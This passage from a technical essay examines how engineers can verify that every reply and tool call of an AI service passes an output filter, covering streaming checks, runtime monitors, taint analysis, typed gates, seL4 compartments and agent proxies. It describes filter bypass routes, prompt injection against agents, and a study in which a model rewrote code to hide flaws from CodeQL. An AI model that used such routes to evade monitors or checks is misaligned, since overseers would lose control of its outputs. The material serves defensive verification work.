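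Examining a single trace, however detailed, cannot reveal such a leak either. Schneider explains that whether information flows in a given run depends on what would have happened in other runs. Engineers can instead enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak and can be checked run by run. For example, the server could send one "still working" signal every second, whatever the model is doing.

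The definition also accepts some services that it shouldn't. Suppose two replies are waiting on the server, and a bug releases both when the filter passes the first. The filter acted after the model wrote the second reply, so the purge removes nothing and the comparison finds no difference. The trace rule catches this fault because the server released the second reply although the filter hadn't passed it. Rushby notes in his encryption example that what the intermediaries must do is a separate problem. Both the influence rule and the trace rule are therefore needed.

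There are too many possible sequences to check one by one, so Rushby proved a theorem, with the proof checked by machine, that reduces the task to conditions on single steps. In the chat service, what the user sees must depend only on the user's view of the system. An action by the model must leave that view unchanged. When the filter acts, any change to the user's view must depend only on what the user and the filter could already see. This last condition does expose the bug with two waiting replies, if the engineers define the filter's view as the text it actually reads.

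The deletion test on diagrams has a precedent here too. An early method for verifying such devices was to remove the permitted channels and prove that the remaining parts were isolated from each other. Rushby reports that later work found this method subtly flawed. In a chat service, deletion can mislead if the gate keeps drafts in a temporary folder that the web server also publishes. Deleting the gate removes the folder's only source of text, so the test misses the leak.

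### Streaming

On the streaming route, the server has to decide whether to release each fragment before the model has finished. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the fragments, and let xⱼ be the text up to and including cⱼ. The natural version of the rule is that the server releases cⱼ only after the filter has passed xⱼ. If this rule holds, the text on the user's screen at any moment has passed the filter.

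When a filter checks a reply as it streams, the whole reply may fail even if its early prefixes pass. A recipe for a poison may look like ordinary chemistry until its sixth step. If the filter passes the first five prefixes and blocks the sixth, the user already has five steps that the filter would have refused as part of the whole. The filter can also block a harmless reply too early, because "You should kill" may look alarming until the next fragment, "the frozen process and restart", arrives.

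Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, works this out exactly for a simple filter that blocks a reply once both text patterns in a pair have appeared. In the paper's example, the patterns are the separate words "color" and "shape". The first pattern matches when the fragment "color" arrives, but the match disappears when the next fragment begins with "s" and makes the word "colors". A filter that had permanently recorded the first match would have been wrong. Later, "color" arrives followed by a space, so the match can no longer disappear. When "shape" arrives, the filter withholds that fragment even though the next letter might have been another "s", because it has to decide on the text it has.

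The safest way to check a growing text is to rescan all of it after each fragment, but this repeats a lot of work. For a 16,384-character reply split into 256 fragments of 64 characters, the filter reads 1 + 2 + … + 256 = 32,896 fragments' worth of text. Checking only a fixed window of recent text takes less work but misses matches longer than the window. Frost's filter instead keeps a compact record of every partial match, and he proves that it makes the same decision as a full rescan at every fragment, however the text is split. His two implementations agreed with the rescan in all 101,653 test cases. With 64-character fragments, the longest replies took about 30 milliseconds instead of 97, but rescanning was faster with 512-character fragments.

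Frost, who works for the company whose product uses the filter, claims only that the filter applies its patterns faithfully, not that the patterns catch harmful text. The proof assumes that nobody changes the policy during a stream and that nothing bypasses the filter, which is the coverage the trace rule is meant to establish. The proof applies to text patterns. For a classifier that judges meaning, there is no comparable theorem that a running check that takes little compute agrees with a full reading.

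Developers of such classifiers choose how often to check. *SentGuard* (2026) describes two extremes, checking after every token and checking only the finished reply. The first requires a filter call for every token and often means checking half-formed phrases, while the second can't intervene until the model has finished. *SentGuard* checks whole sentences. While the model writes one sentence, the filter checks the text before it, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) addresses the poison recipe more directly, with a filter that estimates from a partial reply how harmful the likely continuations are. Forecasting improves accuracy but doesn't change the coverage rule. The paper reports that the filter missed fewer unsafe replies than a comparable earlier one, but still missed some.

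A company that needs the stronger guarantee, that users see only text from replies that passed as a whole, has to hold each reply until it is complete. For a homework helper, checking sentence by sentence is probably a reasonable trade for speed. A tool call that sends an email has to be checked as a whole before it runs, because it does nothing until it is complete, and the email can't be recalled once sent.

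### What a monitor can enforce

Some exact rules are impossible to enforce while a system runs. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that they can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. Whether a run satisfies such a property depends on that run alone, and any violation can be detected after finitely many steps and can't be undone later. The trace rule is a safety property because an unchecked release can be detected as soon as it occurs, and a later check doesn't undo the violation.

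Schneider's monitors are automata, machines that change state with each event. For the trace rule, the state is a list of unused passes. When the filter passes a text under the current version, the gate adds an entry with the number, hash, recipient and version. When the company withdraws a version, the gate deletes that version's entries. When the server tries to release a text, the gate looks for a matching entry, removes it and allows the release. If it finds none, the automaton has no next state and the release doesn't happen.

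A gate that never releases anything also satisfies the trace rule. Requiring that every reply that passes the filter eventually reach the user would rule out such a gate, but this requirement isn't a safety property, because a reply that hasn't arrived might still arrive later. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, but Schneider shows that a monitor still can't enforce a limit in seconds, because stopping a program doesn't stop time from passing. So even a gate that guarantees no unchecked reply leaves can't guarantee that the filter answers within two seconds.

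A monitor that can only allow or halt output can't hold a reply until it is complete, because it has to decide on the first fragment before the rest exists. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, described monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), they proved that such monitors can enforce rules that aren't safety properties. The monitor holds back each action while the program continues as if it had happened, then performs the whole series once it has confirmed that the series is valid. A gate that collects fragments and displays them only when the complete reply has passed works this way. The rule it enforces, that users receive only complete, approved replies, isn't a safety property, because showing half a reply breaks the rule in a way that showing the rest can repair.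 Insertion lets the gate show a refusal message in place of a blocked reply.

The 2005 paper also gives a standard that rules out the gate that blocks everything. A monitor must be *sound*, meaning its output always obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning it preserves behaviour that already obeyed the rule. For an output filter, transparency means that an approved reply arrives unaltered.

What a monitor can enforce therefore depends on which events it controls. Basin and colleagues (2012) separated the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, extended this distinction to a range of levels of control. The gate in the chat service controls releases but can only observe the clock and the company's decision to withdraw a policy version, so it can enforce "no release under a withdrawn version"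 but not "the company withdraws a faulty version within an hour".

This limit matters most for agents. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then decide whether to really send it after seeing what the agent does with the reply, because no one can reply until the email is sent. An agent's later steps usually depend on the real results of earlier ones, so the gate can't hold all the tool calls until the task ends and has to treat each one as a separate release.

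## Can a program be checked for paths that skip the filter?

In a real service, the paths by which text can leave are spread over thousands of lines of code, and nobody has a complete diagram of them. Engineers can trace the AI model's text through the code with taint analysis, write the code so that the compiler rejects any path that releases unchecked text, or search every behaviour of a small mathematical model of the service.

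### Following the text through the code

Taint analysis marks data from a chosen origin, the source, and follows the mark through a program to see whether it can reach a sensitive operation, the sink. Security teams mostly use it to find places where untrusted input reaches a database or a command line. To check that the filter covers every path, engineers declare the call that returns the model's reply as the source, and every call that writes to the user or runs a tool as a sink. They declare the filter as a barrier, where the analysis removes the mark.

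Part of the chat service might look like this in pseudocode:

```
reply = model.generate(prompt)
draft = reply + footer
try:
    if filter.check(draft, user) == ALLOW:
        send(user, draft)
except Timeout:
    send(user, draft)
```

The analysis marks `reply`, then marks `draft` because the program builds `draft` from `reply`. This second step is called propagation. Inside the ALLOW branch, the barrier removes the mark, so the analysis doesn't report the first `send`. The time-out branch skips the barrier, so the analysis reports a path from `model.generate` to the second `send`. It finds this path by reading the code, without waiting for the filter to time out.

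The result depends on how the engineers define the barrier. If they treat text as clean once the program passes it to `filter.check`, the analysis will accept a service in inspect-only mode. The barrier should be the branch on which the verdict equals ALLOW, and it should mark only the variable that the filter read as clean.

Sources need similar care when a service uses more than one model. Suppose a second model translates each approved reply into French. According to *Sightline* (2026), existing analyses either drop all marks at a model call, copy the marks of the inputs to the output, or treat the output as a new source. The approved reply no longer has a mark, so only the last approach marks the French text, which no filter has checked. An analysis of coverage should therefore treat every model call as a source.

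The list of sinks can also be incomplete. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) points out that analysers rely on lists written in advance, while real projects often have undocumented ways in and out. If nobody lists the crash reporter as a sink, the analysis won't report replies that leave through it. The paper proposes having a language model suggest missing entries, then testing each suggestion against the program. Asking a language model to do the whole job works less well. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), GPT-5.5 read the code, the prompt template and a sample output, and judged whether an attacker's text could get through the model to a given sink. It found only 39.1% of the real flows. That task is harder than checking coverage, since it includes predicting how the model will use its prompt, but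 the result is a reason not to accept an AI's review as evidence that no path skips the filter.

### When a clean report means nothing

An analyser usually doesn't read the code of the libraries that a program calls. It relies on summaries, short hand-written descriptions of how each library function passes data from its inputs to its outputs. If a function has no summary, many analysers assume that it passes on nothing. Consider a service that formats replies before sending them:

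```
reply = model.generate(prompt)
page = markdown.render(reply)
send(user, page)
```

This program never calls the filter. If `markdown.render` has no summary, the analysis drops the mark at that call and reports no problems, as it would for a safe program. Toolmakers could instead assume that an unknown function passes on any mark it receives, but that would cause many false alarms.

Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, measured how easily a real flaw can escape detection through such gaps. They tested CodeQL, the analyser behind GitHub's code scanning, on 172 flows that it had correctly reported in JavaScript packages with published vulnerabilities. For each flow, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the alert and the functions involved, but nothing about CodeQL's inner workings, and asked it to rewrite one function so that the flaw remained, the change looked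 like routine maintenance, and the alert disappeared. The model made three independent attempts per flow, which produced 514 valid rewrites. One author examined all of them, and a second rechecked every apparent success. In 70 rewrites, the alert disappeared and the flaw remained. At least one attempt succeeded for 26.2% of the flows, at a cost of about 51 cents per lost alert.

In 64 of the 70 rewrites, CodeQL lost the mark inside a function that it already had a summary for, because the summary was incomplete. The most common case, with 43 rewrites, was JavaScript's standard function for parsing web addresses, where CodeQL carried the mark to the query part of the address but not to the path.

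Another gap involves code more like the chat service's. CodeQL followed text through `join`, which combines a list of strings into one, when the program wrote out the whole list in one place, but not when it built the list piece by piece. A streaming server builds its list this way if it appends each fragment and joins them at the end. The gap appeared in CodeQL's checks for shell commands. Its summaries differ partly from check to check, so a team writing its own coverage check would have to test whether that check has the same gap.

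Cao and colleagues also asked the same model to tidy the same functions without showing it the alerts, and none of those 516 rewrites made an alert disappear. Ordinary refactoring seems fairly safe. The risk comes from editing until the alert clears, which is how a hurried developer or an automated repair tool may well work. Running more tools helped only partly. Of the 30 rewrites that allowed a comparison of three analysers, 16 went undetected by all three. The flaws were mostly of one kind, in one language, so the rates might differ for a coverage check. Still, if CodeQL reports an unchecked release on the retry route and the alert disappears after a coding assistant rewrites the error handler, that is weak evidence of a repair. Making the filter time out in a test copy and checking whether output is still released would give much better evidence.

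A more systematic response is to prove that the summaries are complete. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, call a summary sound if it includes every flow that can occur. In their system, a language model writes the summary, and a separate program lists every conceivable flow from an input to an output and tries to prove that those missing from the summary cannot occur.

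For example, a function `record(log, reply)` might write a reply to a log and return a status. Its summary lists one flow of text, from `reply` to `log`, so the checker has to rule out flows from `log` to `reply` and from either of them to the status. If nothing in the function alters the memory that holds `reply`, no text from the log can get into it. If the status is always one of a few constants, no text can get into the status either. When these simple arguments fail, the checker works out which flows the functions that `record` calls would have to exclude, and checks those functions the same way.

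Kishor and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tried this on 97 summaries for six programs in the language Go. One summary can describe many versions of a function, so the 97 covered 2,535 functions, and the checker proved the summaries sound for 93% of them. For more than 2,000 functions, though, the summary was just that everything flows everywhere, which can't leave anything out, so the 93% is weaker evidence about hard cases than it seems. The gain in speed is more impressive. Without the summaries, taint analysis hit a 30-minute limit on three of the six programs. With them, it finished those three in times ranging from 17 seconds to three and a half minutes, including the time to check the summaries.

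These proofs assume that threads don't touch the same memory without coordination, that the program avoids certain unsafe features, and that the summaries of Go's standard library are correct. They also track only copies of data, so a clean result can support the claim that no unchecked text gets out, but not the stricter claim that the model influences the user only through the filter.

### Making the compiler reject a bypass

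Taint analysis looks for mistakes in finished code. Engineers can instead write the code so that the mistake doesn't compile. A compiler gives each value a type, such as number or text, and rejects a program that passes a value of the wrong type to a function. The chat service can have a separate type for text that the filter has allowed:

```
module gate
    type CheckedText               // only this module can create one
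        private body, recipient

    function check(text, recipient)
        if classifier(text, recipient) == ALLOW
            return CheckedText(text, recipient)
        else
            return REFUSED         // blocked, failed or timed out

    function release(item: CheckedText)
        network.send(item.recipient, item.body)
```

If a programmer writes `release(draft)` in the error handler, the compiler rejects it, because `draft` is ordinary text and the error handler can't create a `CheckedText`. The same restriction applies to the cache, the streaming code and any route added later. A tool runner can likewise be written to accept only a `CheckedCall`. To check coverage, a reviewer reads the gate module, perhaps a few dozen lines, rather than the whole service.

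The reviewer must also confirm that no code outside the gate calls `network.send` directly, which a rule in the build system can enforce. Many languages let a programmer relabel a value, for example with a cast, and the build must forbid that too. The body must be unchangeable, or other code could edit it after the check. Types can't catch a stale verdict, so `release` must also compare policy versions while the program runs. If the cache is a separate program that stores plain bytes, the code that turns those bytes back into a `CheckedText` needs the same scrutiny as `check`, because it also creates `CheckedText` values. Types also can't stop another program on the same machine from opening its own network connection, so preventing that requires isolation between processes.

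### Google's experience with safe types

The largest test of this idea comes from web security. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets text onto a web page and the visitor's browser runs it as code. The defence works like an output filter. All untrusted text must pass through a cleaning step before it reaches the page, and one forgotten path is enough for an attack. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) reported that decades of code inspection and testing had not eliminated these flaws from complex applications. Google hardened the programming interfaces with types, so that a function that writes to a page accepts only values that have been through an approved route. *Safe Coding* (2025), also from Google, explains that these flaws persist because the safety of one line often depends on facts about the whole program, which programmers can't reliably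 keep in mind.

Trusted Types apply the same rule inside the browser. While the page is running, the browser blocks plain text from reaching the dangerous functions, so the rule also covers code that Google's compiler never processed. PortSwigger's *Internal deployment has nullified elusive, complex threat since 2019* reported that Google had turned this on for more than 130 services. Engineers afterwards found no cases in those services of the scripting attack that Trusted Types target, in which the page's own scripts insert the hostile text. According to the article, static analysis may miss over 60% of such flaws. *Secure by Design* (Dworken and Weichselbaum, 2025) reported that critical web vulnerabilities across all of Google's web applications had fallen by more than a factor of ten while the number of applications grew.

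These are Google's figures about its own products, and it introduced other defences during the same years, so nobody can say how much of the fall is due to types. But the results do show that the approach is practical for more than toy programs. They are also consistent with forgotten paths having been the main problem.

The code that creates the trusted values can still be wrong, as PortSwigger warns. In a submission to NIST on software security, Google argued that safe frameworks let engineers focus verification on a few core components. A successful compilation justifies confidence only if those components, such as the gate in the chat service, are correct.

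### Agents that write typed programs

Checking an agent is harder because the model may write some of the code that runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent uses its tools by writing a short program in Scala, which runs only if it compiles. The program needs an object called a capability to open a file or reach the network, and the type of each piece of code lists the capabilities it can use.

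Secret files arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`, which marks text that may not leave, the reverse of `CheckedText`. The agent's program can transform the contents only with a function that holds no capabilities and so can't write to a file or send a message. If the agent tries to print a secret, it gets a row of asterisks, while the user sees the real text on a separate channel.

Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper with two models in 131 trials each. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 hidden malicious instructions and added 11 direct requests for secrets. With the wrapper, neither model leaked a secret. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets safe in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. These averages are high because most trials used hidden instructions, which rarely worked. MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 trials with direct requests. The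 restriction had little effect on performance. On simulated customer-service tasks, the three models tested did slightly better writing Scala than calling tools in the usual way. On software repairs, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

The guarantee comes from the type rules, since a few hundred trials can't establish one. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof in Lean that an extended version of these rules is safe. The proof covers a small formal language, so the trusted computing base still includes the Scala compiler, the capability library and the system that runs the compiled code. *LACUNA* (2026) tests a related design more directly, with roughly 400 combinations of fixed code and generated snippets that the compiler should either accept or reject.

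The types also cover only the program itself. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that once the agent's code starts an external command, the protection depends on the list of permitted commands, and that the types don't prevent leaks through timing. An output filter could use the same technique if the agent's code received the gate's `release` function but no capability for the network. Converting existing code may not be too hard. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that Scala's standard collections library, about 30,000 lines long, needed only small and simple changes to work with capability tracking.

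### Searching for a bad time-out

Model checking is better suited to faults that depend on the order of messages, such as an answer that arrives after the server has stopped waiting for it. Types and taint analysis don't help much with these. Engineers describe the service as a state machine, which lists the states the service can be in and the steps between them, and a program explores every state those steps can reach.

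For the retry route, the state records where the draft is, which attempt the filter is on, and whether the filter has passed the draft:

```
writing            →  checking, try 1
checking, try n    →  released, passed = yes    filter returns "allow"
checking, try n    →  blocked                   filter returns "block"
checking, try n    →  timed out, try n          no answer in time
timed out, try 1   →  checking, try 2           error handler asks again
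timed out, try 2   →  released, passed = no     error handler gives up
```

The rule is that no reachable state may combine "released" with "passed = no". The model checker starts from "writing", lists every state that it can reach in one step, then in two, and continues until it finds nothing new. It reaches eight states here, and one breaks the rule. The checker then prints the shortest route to that state, known as a counterexample:

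```
writing → checking, try 1 → timed out, try 1
        → checking, try 2 → timed out, try 2 → released, passed = no
```

In this run, the filter timed out twice and the error handler sent the draft anyway. The engineer fixes this by changing the last step so that a second time-out leads to "blocked". The checker runs again, reaches seven states, and finds none that breaks the rule. This proves that no possible run of this state machine breaks the rule.

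The real code may behave differently from the state machine. In the machine, the error handler sends the same draft to the filter again. Suppose the programmer wrote the handler to request a new draft from the model instead. The filter times out on draft A, the model writes draft B, and the server sends B to the filter. Then a late "allow" arrives for A. If the server treats it as the verdict on B, it releases a draft that the filter hasn't finished checking. The seven-state machine has no late answers and no second draft, so its proof is still correct even though the service has a bypass. An engineer who adds both to the machine will get a new counterexample, and can fix the fault by tying each verdict to a hash of the draft it applies to.

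Engineers can look for such differences by replaying the service's logs through the state machine. If a log contains a step that the machine doesn't allow, such as a verdict that arrives after a time-out, either the machine or the service is wrong. Engineers can also generate the error-handling code from the machine, which removes one source of human error but adds the generator to the trusted computing base.

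Adding detail to the machine quickly multiplies the number of states to check. Ten simultaneous users with seven states each give 7¹⁰ combinations, or about 282 million. Checking just one user isn't enough, because users share the filter's queue, where the verdict on one user's reply could end up attached to another's. Engineers usually model two or three users and argue that more wouldn't add a new kind of fault.

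### Checking security hooks in Linux

A well-documented attempt to check coverage directly in a large existing codebase dates from 2002, when Linux developers were adding security hooks to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each hook calls a security module, which decides whether an operation on a file, network connection or similar object may go ahead. The developers placed the hooks by hand throughout the code and wanted every sensitive operation to come after one.

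Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, tested this by adding two type labels, "checked" and "unchecked". Their scripts labeled each sensitive object "unchecked" where it first appeared in a function, and marked functions that operate on such objects as requiring "checked" ones. An authorization hook changed its object's label to "checked". CQUAL, a tool that infers such labels across C programs, then reported every path on which an unchecked object reached a function that required a checked one.

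For four parts of Linux 2.4.9, CQUAL reported 524 such paths, most of them false alarms. Many led to functions that only set up an object or count how many programs use it, which doesn't need permission. After Zhang and colleagues identified these functions by hand, 126 reports remained.

One report led to a flaw that the researchers showed an attacker could exploit. A Linux program refers to an open file by a number. When a program asked to lock a file, the kernel looked up the number and the hook checked the file it found. A later function then looked up the number again and locked whatever file it found. In between, another thread of the attacker's program could make the number refer to a different file, so the kernel locked a file that the hook had never checked. Some programs, including the login program, need to lock a file that any user can read, so the flaw could have caused serious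 problems. Linux developers adopted a fix. A chat service can have the same flaw if its verdicts refer to a reply by number instead of by a hash of its text.

Other reports were about checks that were arguably left out on purpose. For example, a program that had mapped a file into memory could keep reading it without further checks, even if the permissions had changed. The developers replied that checking every read was optional, and they documented the exception. An analysis can find such a path, but people have to decide whether to close it or list it as an exemption.

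Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang also built tools that observe the hooks on a running kernel (*Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, 2002). Those tools would probably not have found the locking flaw, because well-behaved programs don't switch files halfway through a request. The static analysis could miss flaws too. It ignored global variables, which made up less than 2% of the sensitive objects, and it could wrongly treat an object as checked if the program had copied it out of another object. The absence of a report therefore did not prove that part of the kernel safe. A later change to the Linux kernel's *fs* code fixed another hook, in the same family of file commands, that could record the wrong owner when two requests ran at once.

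### Rerunning the analysis after each change

These results hold only for the version of the code that the engineers analysed. Zhang and colleagues reran their analysis on Linux 2.4.18 and found that it needed little manual work apart from sorting out false alarms. On a desktop computer of the time, the three kernel builds took about 30 minutes, the labelling took one minute and CQUAL took ten. Kishor and colleagues have the language model write its summaries once, but recheck them after every change to the program, because a changed function may add a flow that its old summary leaves out. When an analysis takes only a few minutes, a company can run it on each proposed change to its chat service and reject any change that opens a path around the gate.

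Type checking happens whenever the program compiles, so it needs no separate schedule. State machines are the most likely to go out of date, because a programmer can change the error handler without updating the machine, and the old proof will still succeed. The team can require an updated machine with any change to the retry code, or replay new logs through the machine after each release.

A clean report can become false even when the service's own code hasn't changed, because a library upgrade can make a summary wrong or a new analytics tool can add a sink that nobody has declared. To guard against this, engineers can keep deliberately broken versions of the service, with at least one bypass on each route, and run the analysis on those as well. If the analysis stops reporting a planted bypass, the clean report on the real service can't be trusted until somebody finds out why. Rewriting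 the planted bypasses in several natural ways makes the test stricter and needn't cost much. Cao and colleagues spent about $23 on the language model for all 514 of their rewrites.

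## Can a system be built so that nothing leaves except through the filter?

Engineers must repeat these analyses whenever the service's code changes, because any change might open a new route. They can avoid much of that work by running the model and the code around it in a compartment whose only outward connection leads to the filter. A bug in the error handler can still lose or garble replies, but it can't send them anywhere except the filter. Coverage then depends on the isolation layer that keeps the compartments apart and on a diagram of which compartment may send to which.

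### Assured pipelines

The idea comes from work on printing secret documents. *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies* (Boebert and Kain, 1985) described a computer whose hardware checked every attempt to access memory. Boebert and Kain wanted to guarantee that no page reached the printer without its secrecy label. They called the arrangement an *assured pipeline*, a subsystem that data must pass through to get from a particular source to a particular destination. The paper was reprinted in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989).

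Boebert and Kain listed three things to prove: that no page can avoid the labeller, that nothing can alter a page between labelling and printing, and that the labeller chooses the right label. Engineers can prove the third by examining the labeller's program, but the first two depend on the system it runs on. The equivalents for an output filter are that no output can avoid the filter, that nothing can alter an output after filtering, and that the filter judges outputs correctly.

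The integrity policies of the time ranked data and programs by trustworthiness, which doesn't suit a pipeline. If labelled and unlabelled pages have the same rank, a hostile program that can write unlabelled pages can also tamper with labelled ones. If labelled pages rank higher, the labeller has to write to a higher rank than its own, which the policy forbids. The labeller then needs an exemption, and somebody has to prove that no program can abuse it.

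Boebert and Kain replaced the ranks with a table, a method now known as type enforcement. Every running program belongs to a domain, every piece of data has a type, and the table lists what each domain may do with each type. For the chat service, the table could look like this:

| Domain | Drafts | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | read, write | no access |
| Filter | read | read, write |
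| Sender | no access | read |

Only the sender can use the network. Suppose the filter times out twice and the error handler, which runs in the model server's domain, tries to send the draft anyway. The attempt fails because the handler can't reach the network or write approved text, and the sender can't read drafts. We can know this without reading the handler's code, and the same applies to the streaming code. A cache can hold approved text as long as only the filter writes to it, but the sender still has to check that a stored verdict is current.

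The proof has the same structure as the table. Boebert and Kain first needed to prove that the hardware enforces whatever table it holds, which is hard but covers every pipeline on the machine. Inspecting the table then shows that only the labeller writes labelled pages and that the printer program reads nothing else. The labeller needed an ordinary program proof. They planned only informal methods for the printer program, because such programs are complex and depend on the particular machine. The chat service's sender is a similar weak spot, since it might send one user's approved reply to another user.

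Type enforcement later reached Linux through the US National Security Agency. In Linux Journal's *Some Thoughts on the Occasion of the NSA Linux Release*, Boebert recommended it for special-purpose machines such as mail servers, with every unneeded function removed, and warned against expecting it to make a general-purpose system safe. *Security Anti-Pattern* (2008) gives an example from the resulting system, SELinux: an incoming process may write to a virus scanner but not read from it, and the scanner may write to an outgoing process. The same method can connect several filters in a row. *Using Type Enforcement to Assure a Configurable Pipeline*, by Hoffman, Greve and Smith, describes a mail guard whose administrator chooses the filters and their order, while type enforcement ensures that mail passes through them in that order.

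### Separation kernels and seL4

These guarantees depend on the operating system, and Linux is far too large to analyse completely. In 1981 Rushby proposed a much smaller foundation, the separation kernel, which divides one computer into compartments that can communicate only through channels the designer has declared. Device drivers, networking and file storage run inside compartments, so a fault in one compartment can affect another only through a declared channel.

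The best-known verified kernel that can do this is seL4. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) reports that seL4 has 10,000 lines of code and about 480,000 lines of machine-checked proof. The proof shows that the kernel's C code behaves as an abstract specification describes. Later work extended the proof to information flow between compartments, the kind of property that noninterference defines precisely.

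Iammongkol and colleagues also list what a system built on seL4 has to assume. The specification has to capture what people wanted, and the hardware has to work as described. Processor flaws such as Spectre and Meltdown can break properties that the proof takes for granted. Start-up code, device drivers and machine-specific code lie outside the proof. Their own system did not use the fully verified configuration of seL4, so a buyer who is told that a system runs on seL4 should ask which configuration the proof covers.

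The kernel proof also can't show that the connection diagram is right. If an engineer declares a channel from the model to the network card, seL4 will provide it. Somebody has to check that every path in the diagram from the model to the outside goes through the gate, but a diagram with eight boxes is much easier to check than the code inside them.

### A verified gate

Iammongkol and colleagues built such an eight-box system to control requests entering a web service, and the same layout would suit a gate on a model's output. Unverified components handle the network card, the networking software and the encryption. The request then reaches a verified extractor, which picks out the relevant fields and gets the user's identity and request count from two unverified helpers. The gate checks all this against its rules, and the application receives only what the gate accepts. Because seL4 separates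 the components, a bug in the helper that identifies users could assign somebody the wrong role, but it couldn't alter the gate.

The extractor packs its findings into a form, which the gate copies into a 75-byte record along with the current rules. The gate accepts the record if the user has made fewer than 50 requests in the current minute and at least one of eight rules matches the request's address, its method, the user's role and the user's permissions. The tools generate the gate's C code from a 245-line specification. F*, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and Z3, an automatic solver, prove that the code accepts every record that meets the specification and rejects all others. They also prove that the code stays within its own memory and always finishes. A short proof on paper connects the specification to the access policy. F* and Z3 verify the extractor separately.

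Because the proof covers every record, an administrator can change the rules without a new proof. Unused rule slots hold a reserved value that no request can match, so a gate with no rules refuses everything, without a programmer having to set that default.

An output gate could probably use the same method. To release text b to recipient c, it would check that

verdict = ALLOW ∧ checked hash = hash(b) ∧ checked recipient = c ∧ version = current

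All four are comparisons between fixed-length fields, which the method handles well. The code that computes the hash would need its own proof, and the gate would need a way to mark single-use passes as used.

Exact comparison also avoids a common bug. The OPNsense firewall once checked whether a permitted address appeared anywhere in the requested one, so an attacker could reach a forbidden address by adding `?api/core/menu` to it. A program that searches a classifier's answer for the word "allow" has the same fault, because it also accepts "I can't allow this".

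Several parts are still trusted without proof. Hand-written code copies the values into the record, and a value in the wrong position would silently corrupt the decision. Iammongkol and colleagues left this code unproved, arguing that it has no branches and a reader can check it against the record's layout. They also trust the C compiler and the proof tools.

The theorem covers only what the gate decides about requests that reach it. Whether every request reaches the gate depends on seL4 and the connection diagram, which the theorem doesn't cover. Only seven of the project's 391 tests ran the complete system, all in an emulator. The evidence for the gate's decisions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the assembled system.

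### Where to check an agent

An agent can act through many tools, so engineers have to decide where to put the checkpoint. One option is a proxy, a separate program that relays every tool call. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents one called the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), built in about 910 lines of Python. Each call passes through four layers of checks, and any layer can refuse it. ARM also keeps a graph that records every refused call and where each piece of data came from.

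The refused calls matter because a refusal can leak information. Suppose a hostile web page tells an agent to read the computer's password file. The proxy refuses the call. The agent concludes from the refusal that the file exists, and emails "shadow file exists" to the attacker. An analysis that only tracks copied data would miss this leak, because the email contains nothing copied from the file. ARM therefore treats the first call after a refusal as influenced by the refusal, and refuses that call too.

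Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built attacks. It blocked each in under a millisecond, while a simpler version that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session missed all three. Chinaei reports no false-positive rates and no trials with a live model. False positives could be a serious problem because, read literally, the published algorithm links each refusal to the next call and refuses that call too, so a single harmless mistake might block the rest of the session.

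ARM's coverage depends on the proxy being the only way to reach the tools. Chinaei calls this "an operational assumption" that code alone can't guarantee. The proxy also inspects only the call itself. If it lets an agent run a script, the script can open its own network connection and send data that the proxy doesn't inspect.

*Kairos* puts the checkpoint lower, where the agent's whole environment meets the host computer. The agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and has three channels to the outside for files, network traffic, and text exchanged with the user. A tool call and a script that send the same request look identical at this boundary. File changes go to a private copy until the monitor approves them, and a network proxy can hold requests back. A written policy approves actions whose destination or command comes from a trusted source. Doubtful actions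 go to a second language model, which can release or refuse them.

Kairos guarantees that nothing leaves through these three channels unless the monitor releases it, even if the agent is entirely hostile. The guarantee assumes that no other channel exists and that the host and monitor work correctly. It also assumes that the company supplying the agent's model doesn't help the attacker, because the monitor logs traffic to that company but always lets it through.

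On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks with hidden malicious instructions, Kairos cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, against 82.7% without protection. In a related test with a weaker model, where attackers rewrote their instructions after each failure, Kairos cut their success rate from 52.4% to 8.8%. These results are good, but they measure only the monitor's decisions. The tests simulate their tools in memory, so an adapter passed the tool calls to the monitor. No real microVM boundary was involved, so the tests couldn't have revealed a fourth channel. In separate measurements on the real channels, Kairos added a delay of about 2 milliseconds per file operation and 1 millisecond per network request.

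Kairos also doesn't hold back the agent's replies to its user, because harm from text alone is outside its scope. A company that installed it would need to add a text filter to the user's channel before it could correctly claim that "every output is checked."

A company can use the proxy to enforce detailed rules, because the proxy receives calls with a clear meaning, such as "email the finance department". The company can also use the boundary, which receives only an address and some data, to catch anything that bypasses the proxy.

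### A cloud rule that requires a guardrail

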